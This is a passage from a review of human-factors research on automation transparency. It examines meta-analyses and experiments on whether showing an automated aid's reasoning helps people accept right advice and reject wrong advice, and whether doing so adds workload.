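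A random-effects analysis, the kind that Rajabiyazdi used, takes these differences into account. It treats the ten experiments as a sample of the many settings in which someone might use transparency. The standard error of the average is then √[(0.29 + 0.04)/10], or about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.23 ± 1.96 × 0.18. This interval includes zero:

| What the analyst estimates | Estimate | 95% interval |
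|---|---|---|
| The effect, if it is the same everywhere | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| The average effect, if it varies (random effects) | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.59 |
| The true effect in one new, similar setting | 0.23 | −1.09 to 1.55 |

The same ten results can therefore look like a trend towards benefit, a clear benefit or no reliable benefit. The last row is a prediction interval, which Rajabiyazdi proposes using to predict what would happen if designers made a new system transparent. It is much wider than the other intervals because it covers the effect in one setting instead of the average effect across many.

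### Which experiments and comparisons go in

The syntheses also define transparency differently. By Short's account, Sargent and colleagues include explanations of how a system works, its confidence ratings and the raw data it used. An average over all three may fairly summarize the effect of adding information about automation, but it is a less direct test of showing people the system's reasoning, because confidence ratings and raw data may not reveal that reasoning.

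Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded experiments that measured only trust and experiments outside safety-critical fields, such as those on caregiving robots or loan decisions. This made the remaining studies easier to compare but left a much smaller sample.

The average benefit can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the choice of studies. In Mercado's experiment, people rejected wrong advice 12 percentage points more often when the display added reasoning to the basic plan, and a further 14 points more often when it also added uncertainty. The effect of "high transparency" is therefore 26 points compared with the basic plan, but 14 compared with the plan and reasoning. For accepting right advice, the effect is 13 points compared with the basic plan and 2 compared with the plan and reasoning.

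Rajabiyazdi tried to deal with this by separating comparisons that add one type of information from those that add two or more. But a single added type might be the only information about the automation on the screen, or the ninth type on a display that already has eight. People may get much less from the ninth, or have no time to read it.

Inconsistent labels can also make an average misleading. Bhaskara classes both Mercado's fullest display, which stated what the agent was unsure about, and the convoy display that showed the age of the report as high transparency. These two additions had opposite effects on how much wrong advice people accepted, so an average would describe neither display. Researchers can look for the causes of such differences by grouping studies, but there are seldom enough studies to do this. Rajabiyazdi divided ten studies into groups of two, two and six by how many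 tasks participants had, and into groups of one, eight and one by the skill required.

### Small samples and missing results

The experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants. Small experiments miss many real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. With two groups of 20, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.4 and journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of the benefit will be at least about 60% too large. The average of those estimates will also be too large, however many studies it includes.

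Nobody knows how much the omission of unfavourable results has inflated the apparent benefits of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, so their count leaves out any unpublished study that found no benefit. When Rajabiyazdi presented the thesis, the meta-analysis did not yet include tests for publication bias or study quality, and it lacked some data because of incomplete reporting. Published papers can leave out results too. One study in van de Merwe's review measured workload with two questionnaires and reported neither result. In Bhaskara's review, one study ranked its hit rates but did not report the statistics needed to tell whether they differed reliably.

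### Newer syntheses

Two later meta-analyses on related topics do little to settle whether transparency helps on average. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies and finds that people with better situation awareness tend to perform moderately better. This supports one step in the awareness view, but it does not show that transparent displays improve awareness. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, finds that adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change, reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Shifting the tasks could explain both effects, regardless of what the displays showed.

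Researchers can reduce the variation by pooling experiments that share a task, as a group in Western Australia has done with its own vehicle experiments. The resulting estimate is more precise, but it applies most directly to that task.

### What an average can tell a designer

The reviews and Sargent's averages give designers a reason to try transparency and suggest that it usually doesn't add much workload, at least for people who respond to proposals. They are much less useful for predicting how a particular display will perform, and more research might not fix this. In the invented example, a hundred experiments with the same spread of effects would narrow the interval for the average to between 0.12 and 0.34, but the interval for a new setting would still run from about −0.8 to 1.3.

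A designer therefore needs to know what makes the effect larger or smaller, and the system's reliability may be one factor. In two experiments by Short, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school using an automated snowfall forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. The data seemed to help more when the forecast was less reliable, perhaps because people gain more from checking an aid that is often wrong, but this was only a trend.

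The designer can also test the display on its intended users. For van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 ship navigators to learn what navigators need to know to avoid collisions. They then developed displays for an autonomous collision-avoidance system in workshops with five navigators, and tested the displays on 34. Transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance, but not their workload. For a similar ship display, that experiment is probably a better guide than an average that includes drones, cars and nuclear plants.

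## Whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice or only makes them agree more

Transparent displays tend to help people accept right advice, but it is much less clear whether they also help people reject wrong advice. A group at the University of Western Australia has studied this most closely, using versions of the vehicle task, and has found almost no improvement in how often people reject wrong advice. Mercado's experiment, described earlier, found a large improvement, and van de Merwe and colleagues describe a similar study that also found more correct responses. The results may differ because some displays make errors much easier to find than others.

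### How the Recommender's errors show

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the task with 120 missions and up to 60 seconds for each. As before, the participant compares the vehicles on travel time, discoverability (how easily others can spot them) and fuel use, after adjusting for any hazards the map shows on their paths. A lower score is better on all three.

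The right choice is, in effect, the vehicle that is better on the qualities with most of the weight. Here is an invented mission:

| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 45% | 30 | 24, plus 14 for a thunderstorm |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 50 |
| Fuel | 10% | 20 | 15 |

Before the storm, Vehicle 2 is better on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight. The storm raises Vehicle 2's time from 24 to 38. Vehicle 1 is then better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90%, so it is the right choice.

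The Recommender can overlook a hazard or get its size wrong. If it overlooks the storm, it wrongly recommends Vehicle 2. If it counts the storm but adds only 10 minutes, it estimates 34 minutes for Vehicle 2, which is still slower than Vehicle 1's 30, so it correctly recommends Vehicle 1. Tatasciore and colleagues explain that the task includes harmless mistakes like this one to discourage people from choosing Plan B as soon as they notice anything wrong.

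Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays that both show more than the plain display described earlier. The partial display marks the better vehicle on each quality and shows the Recommender's final scores as bars. The full display adds the hazards that the Recommender counted and the amount it added or subtracted for each. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, the partial display gives Vehicle 2 a time of 24, and the participant has to do the sum to see that it should be 38. On the full display, the participant can see that the storm symbol is missing above the bar. If the Recommender adds 10 instead of 14, the full display shows the 10, which the participant can compare with the 14 on the map.

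### Better use of an unreliable aid, but no better rejection

Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned 193 students and local residents to four groups. Each group used one of the two displays, with a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. A mission with a harmless mistake counted as unreliable. The researchers didn't reveal these figures, but told the 65% groups that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% groups that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

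The full display raised the average hit rate from .88 to .94. With the partial display, people's hit rate was about one standard deviation lower with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid. This difference was no longer significant with the full display. People who could see the calculation seemed less inclined to reject good advice just because the aid was often wrong. The awareness view predicts this, since they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the aid's record.

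The hit rate in this study measures more than agreement. To score a hit, a participant had to choose Plan A when it was right and also say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so someone who accepted the right plan but missed a harmless mistake did not score one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from spotting mistakes rather than accepting more advice. An aid that makes more mistakes also gives people more chances to miss one, which could distort comparisons between groups. But the same effects appeared when only the 90 missions that were identical for all four groups were compared.

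The full display did not help people reject more wrong advice. People using the 90% aid rejected 65% of wrong advice with the full display and 67% with the partial one. Among people with the full display, those using the 90% aid rejected less wrong advice than those using the 65% aid, who rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the full display to prevent this kind of misuse.

The results suggest that people checked the full display less closely when the aid was highly reliable, as the attention view predicts. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the full display and 18 with the partial one, and were quickest when people had the full display and the 90% reliable aid. But the researchers did not track where people looked, so some participants may instead have read the calculation without understanding it.

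The 11-point gap between the two aids is also weaker evidence than it seems. There was no such gap with the partial display, but the displays did not differ significantly in this respect. The 90% aid gave wrong advice on at most 12 missions, so a single decision could move a participant's correct rejection rate by eight points or more. Short describes an earlier experiment by Hussein and colleagues in which transparency improved performance on a simulated vehicle task, with no sign that the benefit depended on whether the aid was 70% or 90% reliable.

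### Six experiments combined

Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's vehicle experiments to estimate the average effect of a highly transparent display compared with a less transparent one. A few outcomes were not available from all six experiments.

| Outcome | Average effect of high transparency |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change |
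| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Response bias (c) | More agreement |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

The gain in sensitivity came from a higher hit rate, as with Display A in the earlier invented example. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same pattern. In the two newest experiments, which also let people choose their display in some missions, sensitivity did not improve significantly overall, though the gain in the second was close to significant.

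High transparency probably helped people judge advice but also made them readier to agree with it. Both changes would lead people to accept more right advice, but their effects on how often people rejected wrong advice would roughly cancel out. If people had only become readier to agree, they would have rejected wrong advice less often. In the earlier example, people with the plain display accepted 85% of right advice and rejected 70% of wrong advice, which gave a d′ of 1.56. Suppose a new display leads them to accept 92% of right advice, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong, so d′ stays the same. Signal detection theory implies that they would then reject only about 56% of wrong advice. The combined analysis found no significant fall in how often people rejected wrong advice.

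The transparent display may also help people confirm right advice more than it helps them spot wrong advice. People with a plain display have to do the whole calculation themselves, and they can reject a good plan because of their own slips. Seeing the Recommender's workings should prevent many of those slips. Finding a mistake in the workings can be harder, because it may mean noticing that a symbol is missing.

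The experiments could also have missed a small improvement in rejecting wrong advice. In the two newest ones, each participant completed 50 missions with each display, and the aid gave wrong advice on only ten of those 50. In the smaller of the two, with 73 people, chance alone would give the difference in correct rejection rates a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with less than two for hit rates. Combining six experiments reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

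Transparency has also worsened people's decisions in some earlier experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues note that it can make people too ready to agree, so they reject wrong advice less often. Gegoff and colleagues cite a study in which this bias made people's use of automation less accurate.

### Reasons that exposed an error

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found a large improvement in the rejection of wrong advice in the first of two experiments. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. When a hazard appeared on the map ahead, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Six of RoboLeader's 18 suggestions over three missions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the commander's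 messages, which told them, for example, that a hazard had cleared.

Each experiment had three groups of 20 people. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason for it (such as a possible bomb on the route), and the third saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind the reason. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the reasons included how RoboLeader had weighed the hazards on both routes.

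| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| With reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| With reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| With reason | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| With reason and age of report | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

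(The d′ and c values are approximate, because they come from group averages and not from each person's decisions.)

In the first experiment, showing the reason for a suggestion helped people reject wrong suggestions and barely reduced their acceptance of right ones. People accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions when they saw no reason and 1.14 when they saw one. Of the eight people who accepted all six, six had seen only the suggestion. When the display gave both the reason and the age of the report, the average rose to 2.65.

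Wright and colleagues think that people deferred to RoboLeader because they were unsure what to make of the report's age. The age did not tell them how confident RoboLeader was, and a four-hour-old report might still be correct. Overload seems a less likely cause, because people who saw the age did not report significantly more workload than the others.

Wright and colleagues count each acceptance of a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, but some were probably honest misjudgements. People who saw the report's age took about as long to accept a wrong suggestion (7.9 seconds) as to reject one (8.1 seconds). If they had stopped checking, they would probably have accepted faster. They may have thought about the suggestion and still got it wrong, which would call for clearer information rather than more vigilance.

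In the first experiment, the group that judged RoboLeader's advice best had the lowest average trust, so a designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong display. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 54 with the reason alone, 59 with the suggestion alone, and 62 with the reason and the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant.

The second experiment had a similar pattern of wrong acceptances, but the differences were small and not significant. The extra hazards on the map seem to have mattered more than the reasons. Among people who saw only the suggestion, those with the fuller map rejected 83% of wrong advice, compared with 46% in the first experiment, but they also accepted only 69% of right advice, compared with 93%. Their d′ was almost the same, and they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, 13.2 out of 18 compared with 14.1.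 The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but the fuller map seems to have made people more sceptical of all advice without making them better judges of it. A higher correct rejection rate, like a higher hit rate, is therefore not enough to show better judgement.

The reasons in the first experiment may have worked better than the Recommender's bar graphs because they made errors easier to see. If RoboLeader suggests a detour because of fog, and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the participant can reject the suggestion without doing any arithmetic. In the vehicle task, the participant has to compare several hazards and amounts with those on the map. RoboLeader was also wrong a third of the time, so people had more to gain from checking its advice.

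### Displays that could and could not reveal a bad forecast

Short's two snowfall experiments differed in whether the display could expose an error. Participants had to close a school if they expected six inches of snow or more. The more transparent forecasts came with symbols for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's path. In the first experiment, the symbols always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This would happen if the system read the data correctly but the weather was unpredictable. In the second experiment, the symbols matched the snow that actually fell, so when the system miscalculated, its forecast conflicted with the data beside it.

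People who saw the symbols made fewer correct decisions when the symbols could not reveal forecast errors. When the symbols could, people followed the forecast less often but were no more accurate, because they rejected good forecasts as well as bad ones. Short thinks the symbols were too ambiguous. Participants knew which symbols indicated heavier snow, but not how many inches a given combination meant. About 80% of participants in each experiment made only positive comments about the extra data, although it did not improve decisions in either experiment.

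The second result doesn't fit the attention view, because people agreed with the forecast less, not more. It doesn't fit the awareness view either, which predicts that people would use the data to catch errors, because they didn't do so reliably. It fits the design view better, with the added condition that a display must contain the evidence of an error and people must know how to read it.

### Higher stakes and more checking

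People may also accept wrong advice because they have little to lose. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* by using money to make some vehicle decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty.

When the risk was higher, people checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported more workload. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which checking is more valuable when a wrong choice has worse consequences. Low rejection rates in the laboratory may be partly due to low stakes. But when Tatasciore and colleagues varied the stakes in a similar way in one of their newest experiments, they found no effect on accuracy.

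In Loft's experiment, people with the more transparent display did less checking with the calculator, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider the reduction in checking a benefit, and it would be one if people could learn from the display what they would otherwise have used the calculator to find out. But calculator use and average accuracy could be the same if some people used the display to check the advice while others found it reassuring and stopped checking.

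### When a higher hit rate is enough

Agreeing more is not always a mistake. If an aid is usually right, a person who can't tell whether a particular recommendation is sound should normally accept it. Signal detection theory makes this precise. For a person with a given d′, the response bias that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(W × A) / (R × B)]

W is the share of advice that is wrong, and R is the share that is right. A is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and B is the loss from rejecting right advice.

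In the first of the two newest experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right 80% of the time, and the average results imply a d′ of about 1.8. If rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting bad advice, the best c is ln(0.25)/1.8, or about −0.77. Participants averaged −0.30 with the less transparent display and −0.48 with the more transparent one, so transparency made them agree more, but still less than they should have. They rejected roughly one in ten good recommendations, which outnumbered bad ones four to one. Short's participants made a similar mistake with the 90% reliable forecasts. They would have made more correct decisions by always following the forecast than by using their own judgement.

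So the higher hit rate is a real gain in the vehicle task, where either mistake means sending the worse vehicle. But if accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best c for the same participants is zero, and the more transparent display moved their c further from zero. If it is ten times as bad, the best c is about 0.5, which means they should lean towards rejecting advice.

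The problem is greatest when errors are rare and very harmful. In an invented example, an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, and 99% are right. With the old display, people accept 88% of right advice and reject 67% of wrong advice. With a new display, they accept 94% of right advice but reject only 65% of wrong advice. They therefore accept 594 more right recommendations and two more wrong ones.

| | Old display | New display | New display, slightly worse rejection |
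|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 1,188 | 594 | 594 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 33 | 33 | 35 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 1,221 | 627 | 629 |
| Total cost if accepting wrong advice costs 1,000 | 34,188 | 33,594 | 35,594 |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the new display cuts the total harm nearly in half, and a two-point drop in rejection of wrong advice would hardly matter. If accepting wrong advice is 1,000 times as harmful, the new display reduces the total by less than 2%, because people still accept the same 33 errors. A two-point drop would then add more harm than the higher hit rate prevents. Gegoff and colleagues found a two-point difference in rejection between their displays with the 90% aid, far too small to distinguish from chance.

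More participants would help researchers detect such small differences. Giving each participant more wrong advice would also help, but it would make the aid less reliable, and people may check a less reliable aid more carefully than the one designers plan to use.

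## Whether transparency improves awareness without raising workload

A transparent display can only help people judge advice if they have the time and attention to read it. One view is that a well-designed display should take little effort to read. Another is that busy people will either work harder or skip it. In most experiments, participants with more transparent displays rated their workload no higher, and sometimes lower. There is less evidence about awareness. In a recent experiment with US Army aviators, the researchers concluded that transparency raised workload and harmed awareness, but most of the averages they published suggest otherwise.

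### Displays that added no workload

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three displays for monitoring a small robotic vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. Forty-five students, 15 per display, watched a simulated vehicle follow set routes. The first display had four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second also marked zones where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might harm the vehicle, and zones where conditions would help it. The third added how certain the system was about each zone and the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route.

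The students answered eight questions about the vehicle three times in each of six scenarios. These are the average scores on four of them:

| Question | Status icons | Icons and zones | Icons, zones, certainty and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| What type of hazard did the vehicle last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
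| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The groups with fuller displays did much better on the last two questions, but only because the first display did not contain the answers. Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to count such questions against the first group, so they compared all three groups on four questions that every group had the information to answer. The average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall test found a significant difference among the groups, but no two groups differed significantly on any question, and the abstract reports no difference.

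Neither comparison fully tests awareness. Answers to the hazard questions show that the students read the zones, and answers to the shared questions suggest that this did not distract them much from the icons. But the students only watched and answered questions, so the experiment could not show whether knowing about the hazards would have helped them act.

Workload ratings were also similar. The average NASA-TLX scores were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and neither these nor a quicker rating that students gave during each scenario differed significantly between groups. But because the groups were small and the ratings varied widely, a simple comparison of two groups would have been significant only if they differed by about 13 points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in workload, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot study.

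Some students also seem to have made little use of the additions. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the screen were useful, 11 of the 15 students with the second display named the zones. Of the 15 with the fullest display, 12 named the status icons, three the zones and none the projections. Trust rose only in the group with the second display, from 57 to 61 on a questionnaire. The overall difference between groups in how trust changed was barely significant, and no two groups differed reliably.

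*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that transparency lowered workload. In the study, 22 undergraduates supervised two kinds of agent. One recommended uninhabited vehicles for missions, much as the Recommender does. The other kept a ship on a set path while the participant watched four readings and chose one of five responses, from "OK" to "Full takeover". The more transparent version showed how the first agent had calculated its scores and further analysed the ship's readings. With this version, the average NASA-TLX score fell from 42 to 36, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

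Workload may have fallen as much because of the extra help as because of the transparency. With the plain version, participants had to calculate the vehicle scores from formulas they were given and diagnose the ship's problems from a list of abnormal values. The transparent version did part of both jobs. The result therefore doesn't show that people would find it easier to supervise a system that explained itself without doing more of their work.

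Awareness also improved in this experiment, but only by the participants' own ratings. Xu and colleagues used the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate how well they understand the situation, how much attention they have available and how much attention the situation demands. The score is usually the sum of the first two ratings minus the third. A display that makes a task feel less demanding therefore raises the SART score even if people don't understand the situation any better.

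The combined results of the vehicle experiments in Western Australia also showed lower workload with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues think their display reduced workload because it used icons and bar graphs, whereas earlier studies that found no benefit typically used text. Their 2025 experiment also found lower workload ratings and faster decisions with more information.

### When people have other work to do

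In most of these experiments, participants could give the automation their full attention. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) compared people doing the vehicle task alone with people who also had a second task that the automation did not help with. The second task made people slower and less accurate at using the Recommender, and they reported more workload.

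The fuller display helped people use the Recommender more accurately when they had no second task. When they had a second task, people with the fuller display instead decided faster, trusted the Recommender more and were more willing to agree with it.

This is close to what the attention view predicts. In the earlier invented example, carefully checking a 75% reliable aid saved 20 points on average. Suppose that a check takes ten seconds and that the participant could earn three points a second on the second task. Checking then means giving up 30 points to save 20, so it makes sense to accept the advice unread. A fuller display that cut the check to five seconds would reduce that loss to 15 points and make checking worthwhile again. If people had used the display this way, their accuracy should have risen, as it did when they had no other task, but they seem to have used it to save time instead.

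That may still be a reasonable choice when mistakes are cheap, because it leaves people more time for other work.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. The shorter limit made people less accurate and raised their workload ratings. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but didn't reduce the harm from time pressure.

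The fuller display may still help when time is short. Suppose the shorter limit cuts accuracy from 80% to 72% with the plain display, and from 86% to 78% with the fuller one. Both groups lose eight points, so the fuller display doesn't reduce the effect of time pressure, but people with 12 seconds are still more accurate with it. The real benefit may have been somewhat smaller at 12 seconds than at 25, since an experiment can easily miss a modest difference.

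Competition for attention may therefore matter more than time pressure. A person with 12 seconds can spend all of them on the Recommender, but a person with two tasks has to decide whether to look at the display at all. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation in both studies, as it did in the group's combined analysis.

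### An experiment with Army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested transparency on 24 US Army aviators who had four tasks at once. The aviators had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target, pressed buttons when warning lights came on, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level.

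An adaptive automated system could take over any of these tasks when the aviator seemed overloaded. Vogl and colleagues estimated overload with a computer model that scores how demanding each combination of tasks is, because live readings from the aviators' bodies are too noisy. When the score crossed an upper threshold, the system picked a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower one, the system picked a task to give back. The automation was competent but imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the tracking task.

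The experiment compared two ways of transferring tasks between the aviator and the system. With voluntary handoff, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoff, the system transferred the task itself, and the aviator could not reverse the change.

It also varied transparency. In the transparent conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. In the opaque conditions, the aviators saw only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, in an order that differed between aviators. They answered SAGAT awareness questions during each block.

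Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload, worsened multitasking and system monitoring, and reduced comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency available on request, in training or in quieter phases of flight. They also recommend voluntary handoffs except in emergencies.

### The aviators' scores

The averages do not support most of the conclusions about transparency. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of every performance score in their workload analysis so that higher numbers always meant more workload. The table below restores the original signs of the two relevant scores, so higher is better. The awareness scores run from 0 to 1 and needed no reversal.

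| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System monitoring | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Perception questions | .62 | .51 | .66 | .60 |
| Comprehension questions | .70 | .85 | .57 | .82 |
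| Projection questions | .21 | .36 | .72 | .54 |

The aviators did not report more workload with the panel. Their average NASA-TLX scores differed by at most 2.3 points between conditions, and the lowest average was with the panel and voluntary handoff. Neither type of rating differed significantly between the transparent and opaque conditions.

The claim that transparency raised workload is based on a combined analysis of ten measures. This analysis can show that two sets of scores differ, but the direction of the difference has to be read from the scores themselves. When Vogl and colleagues tested each measure separately, transparency significantly affected only multitasking efficiency and system monitoring. They write that the aviators did better on both without the transparency panel, but their table, read with the reverse scoring they describe, shows better performance with it.

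The same conflict appears when Vogl and colleagues combine the measures into a single score to separate the transparent conditions from the opaque ones. They say a higher score means more efficient work, and they report higher scores without the panel. Yet the two measures with the most weight in that score, multitasking and system monitoring, both have better averages with the panel. Vogl and colleagues do not explain why their conclusion contradicts these averages.

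The awareness results are partly consistent with Vogl and colleagues' conclusion. Comprehension averaged eight percentage points lower with the panel, and most of the loss occurred with forced handoff. But projection was more than 30 points higher with the panel, although they report that opaque displays improved it. In their closing discussion, they credit both transparency and opacity with supporting projection. Perception did not differ significantly. The simple average of scores on the three kinds of question was .65 with the panel and .54 without it.

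The projection scores warrant some caution even if the averages are right, because one question asked how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload. Knowing this is a form of projection, but it is not much like foreseeing a fuel shortage or a conflict with another aircraft.

The eye-tracking results suggest that the panel took some attention away from the aviators' other tasks. With the panel, the aviators looked back less often at the tracking task (an average revisit rate of 2.9, compared with 3.6 without it) and the fuel task (2.1 compared with 2.4). Vogl and colleagues count frequent looks at these fast-changing tasks as good awareness. By that standard the panel reduced awareness, as the attention view would predict, but the aviators' scores on the two tasks did not fall significantly.

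The panel also let the aviators change, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. Any effect of the panel could therefore come from seeing the system's reasoning, from having extra controls or from the work of operating them. The reasoning it showed was about when the system would take over a task, not whether the system was doing the task correctly.

The case for voluntary handoff is stronger. When handoff was voluntary, the aviators did much better on comprehension questions and the radio task, but slightly worse on perception questions. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people may remember this more easily when they made the choice themselves.

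The averages give designers little reason to hide this kind of information by default. If the averages are correct, removing the panel would have made the aviators somewhat less efficient at multitasking and considerably worse at projection, while modestly improving their comprehension. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is neither good evidence that transparency raises workload nor secure evidence of a benefit.

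### Why measures of workload disagree

The measure that detects a display's added workload depends on how people respond to the display. If four operators get a new panel that takes four seconds to read, the first might read it and take four seconds longer to decide, which only decision times would show. The second might read it, hurry to make up the time and feel more strained, which only workload ratings would show. The third might read it and miss a radio call, which only performance on the radio task would show. The fourth might ignore the panel, in which case no measure would show added workload, but the operator would get no benefit from the panel.

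Workload ratings measure how hard people felt they were working, which depends on how much of the display they tried to use. A single rating for a whole block can also miss its hardest moments, but the aviators gave ratings every 30 seconds too.

Transparency can slow decisions even when workload ratings do not rise. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, participants managed a team of uninhabited vehicles defending a base. With more transparent displays they performed better and reported no significant increase in workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. The better performance would justify the delay when planning a mission, but possibly not when avoiding a collision. But van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner or evaluate plans faster.

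A second task measures spare capacity more directly, since people with attention to spare should do well on both tasks. The result depends heavily on the choice of second task, because two tasks interfere more when they need the same senses or the same kind of thinking. A panel that people must look at should therefore compete more with watching warning lights than with listening for a callsign, and an experimenter who used only the listening task might miss the added workload. People also choose which task to prioritize. They can keep up their performance on the second task by accepting the automation's advice without reading it, and the display then appears to add no workload.

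Physiological measures don't depend on people's opinions, but they respond to more than workload. Pupils widen with mental effort and in dim light, so a bright new panel could make them narrower even if it made the work harder. Vogl and colleagues allowed for this by recording half of each aviator's resting baseline with the panel on the screen. The aviators' pupils widened by an average of about 6% during the task with the panel and 9% without it. The difference wasn't significant, and its direction doesn't support the claim that the panel increased workload.

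Subjective and objective measures of workload sometimes agree. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, which reports Mercado's experiment with uninhabited vehicles, found no increase in workload on either. This is better evidence than ratings alone, because objective measures could still detect effort that people underestimate.

Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, propose measuring how efficiently people process the added information, and they demonstrate the method on one participant. A common version of the capacity coefficient applies when either of two sources, A or B, is enough for a decision:

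C(t) = ln S_AB(t) / [ln S_A(t) + ln S_B(t)]

S(t) is the share of decisions that a person has not yet made after t seconds, using A alone, B alone or both together. In an invented example, 50% of decisions remain unmade after ten seconds when a person uses only a map, and 60% when the person uses only the system's explanation. If the person could process both at once without either slowing the other, 30% (0.50 × 0.60) would remain unmade with both on the screen. If 40% actually remain, C is 0.76. A value below 1 means that the two sources interfere with each other.

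This measure is more informative than decision time alone because it compares the combined display with what each part would allow by itself. But in this form it measures only speed, so someone who accepted the advice without reading either source would appear extremely efficient.

### What information overload would look like

Researchers sometimes speak of information overload whenever a fuller display fails to help. A stricter definition is that people do worse with more information than with less because they can't process it all. A display that merely takes effort to read has a cost, but it hasn't overloaded anyone who still makes good decisions and keeps up with other work. Each measure would give a different sign of overload, and each sign could have another cause:

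| Measure | Sign of overload | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | More mental demand, time pressure and frustration, especially at busy moments | An unfamiliar display, or willing effort that improves decisions |
| Decision time | Slower decisions, or decisions that run out of time, with no gain in accuracy | Careful checking that happens to find few errors |
| Second task | More missed signals or late responses | A choice to give the automation priority |
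| Physiology | Signs of greater effort, such as wider pupils, while performance falls | Stress, or a change in the brightness of the screen |
| Awareness questions | Worse answers about things that both displays show | Attention moving to something more useful |

Slower decisions, poorer accuracy or more missed signals would therefore each be weak evidence alone but much stronger evidence together, particularly if the harm grew as people got busier and disappeared when they had more time.

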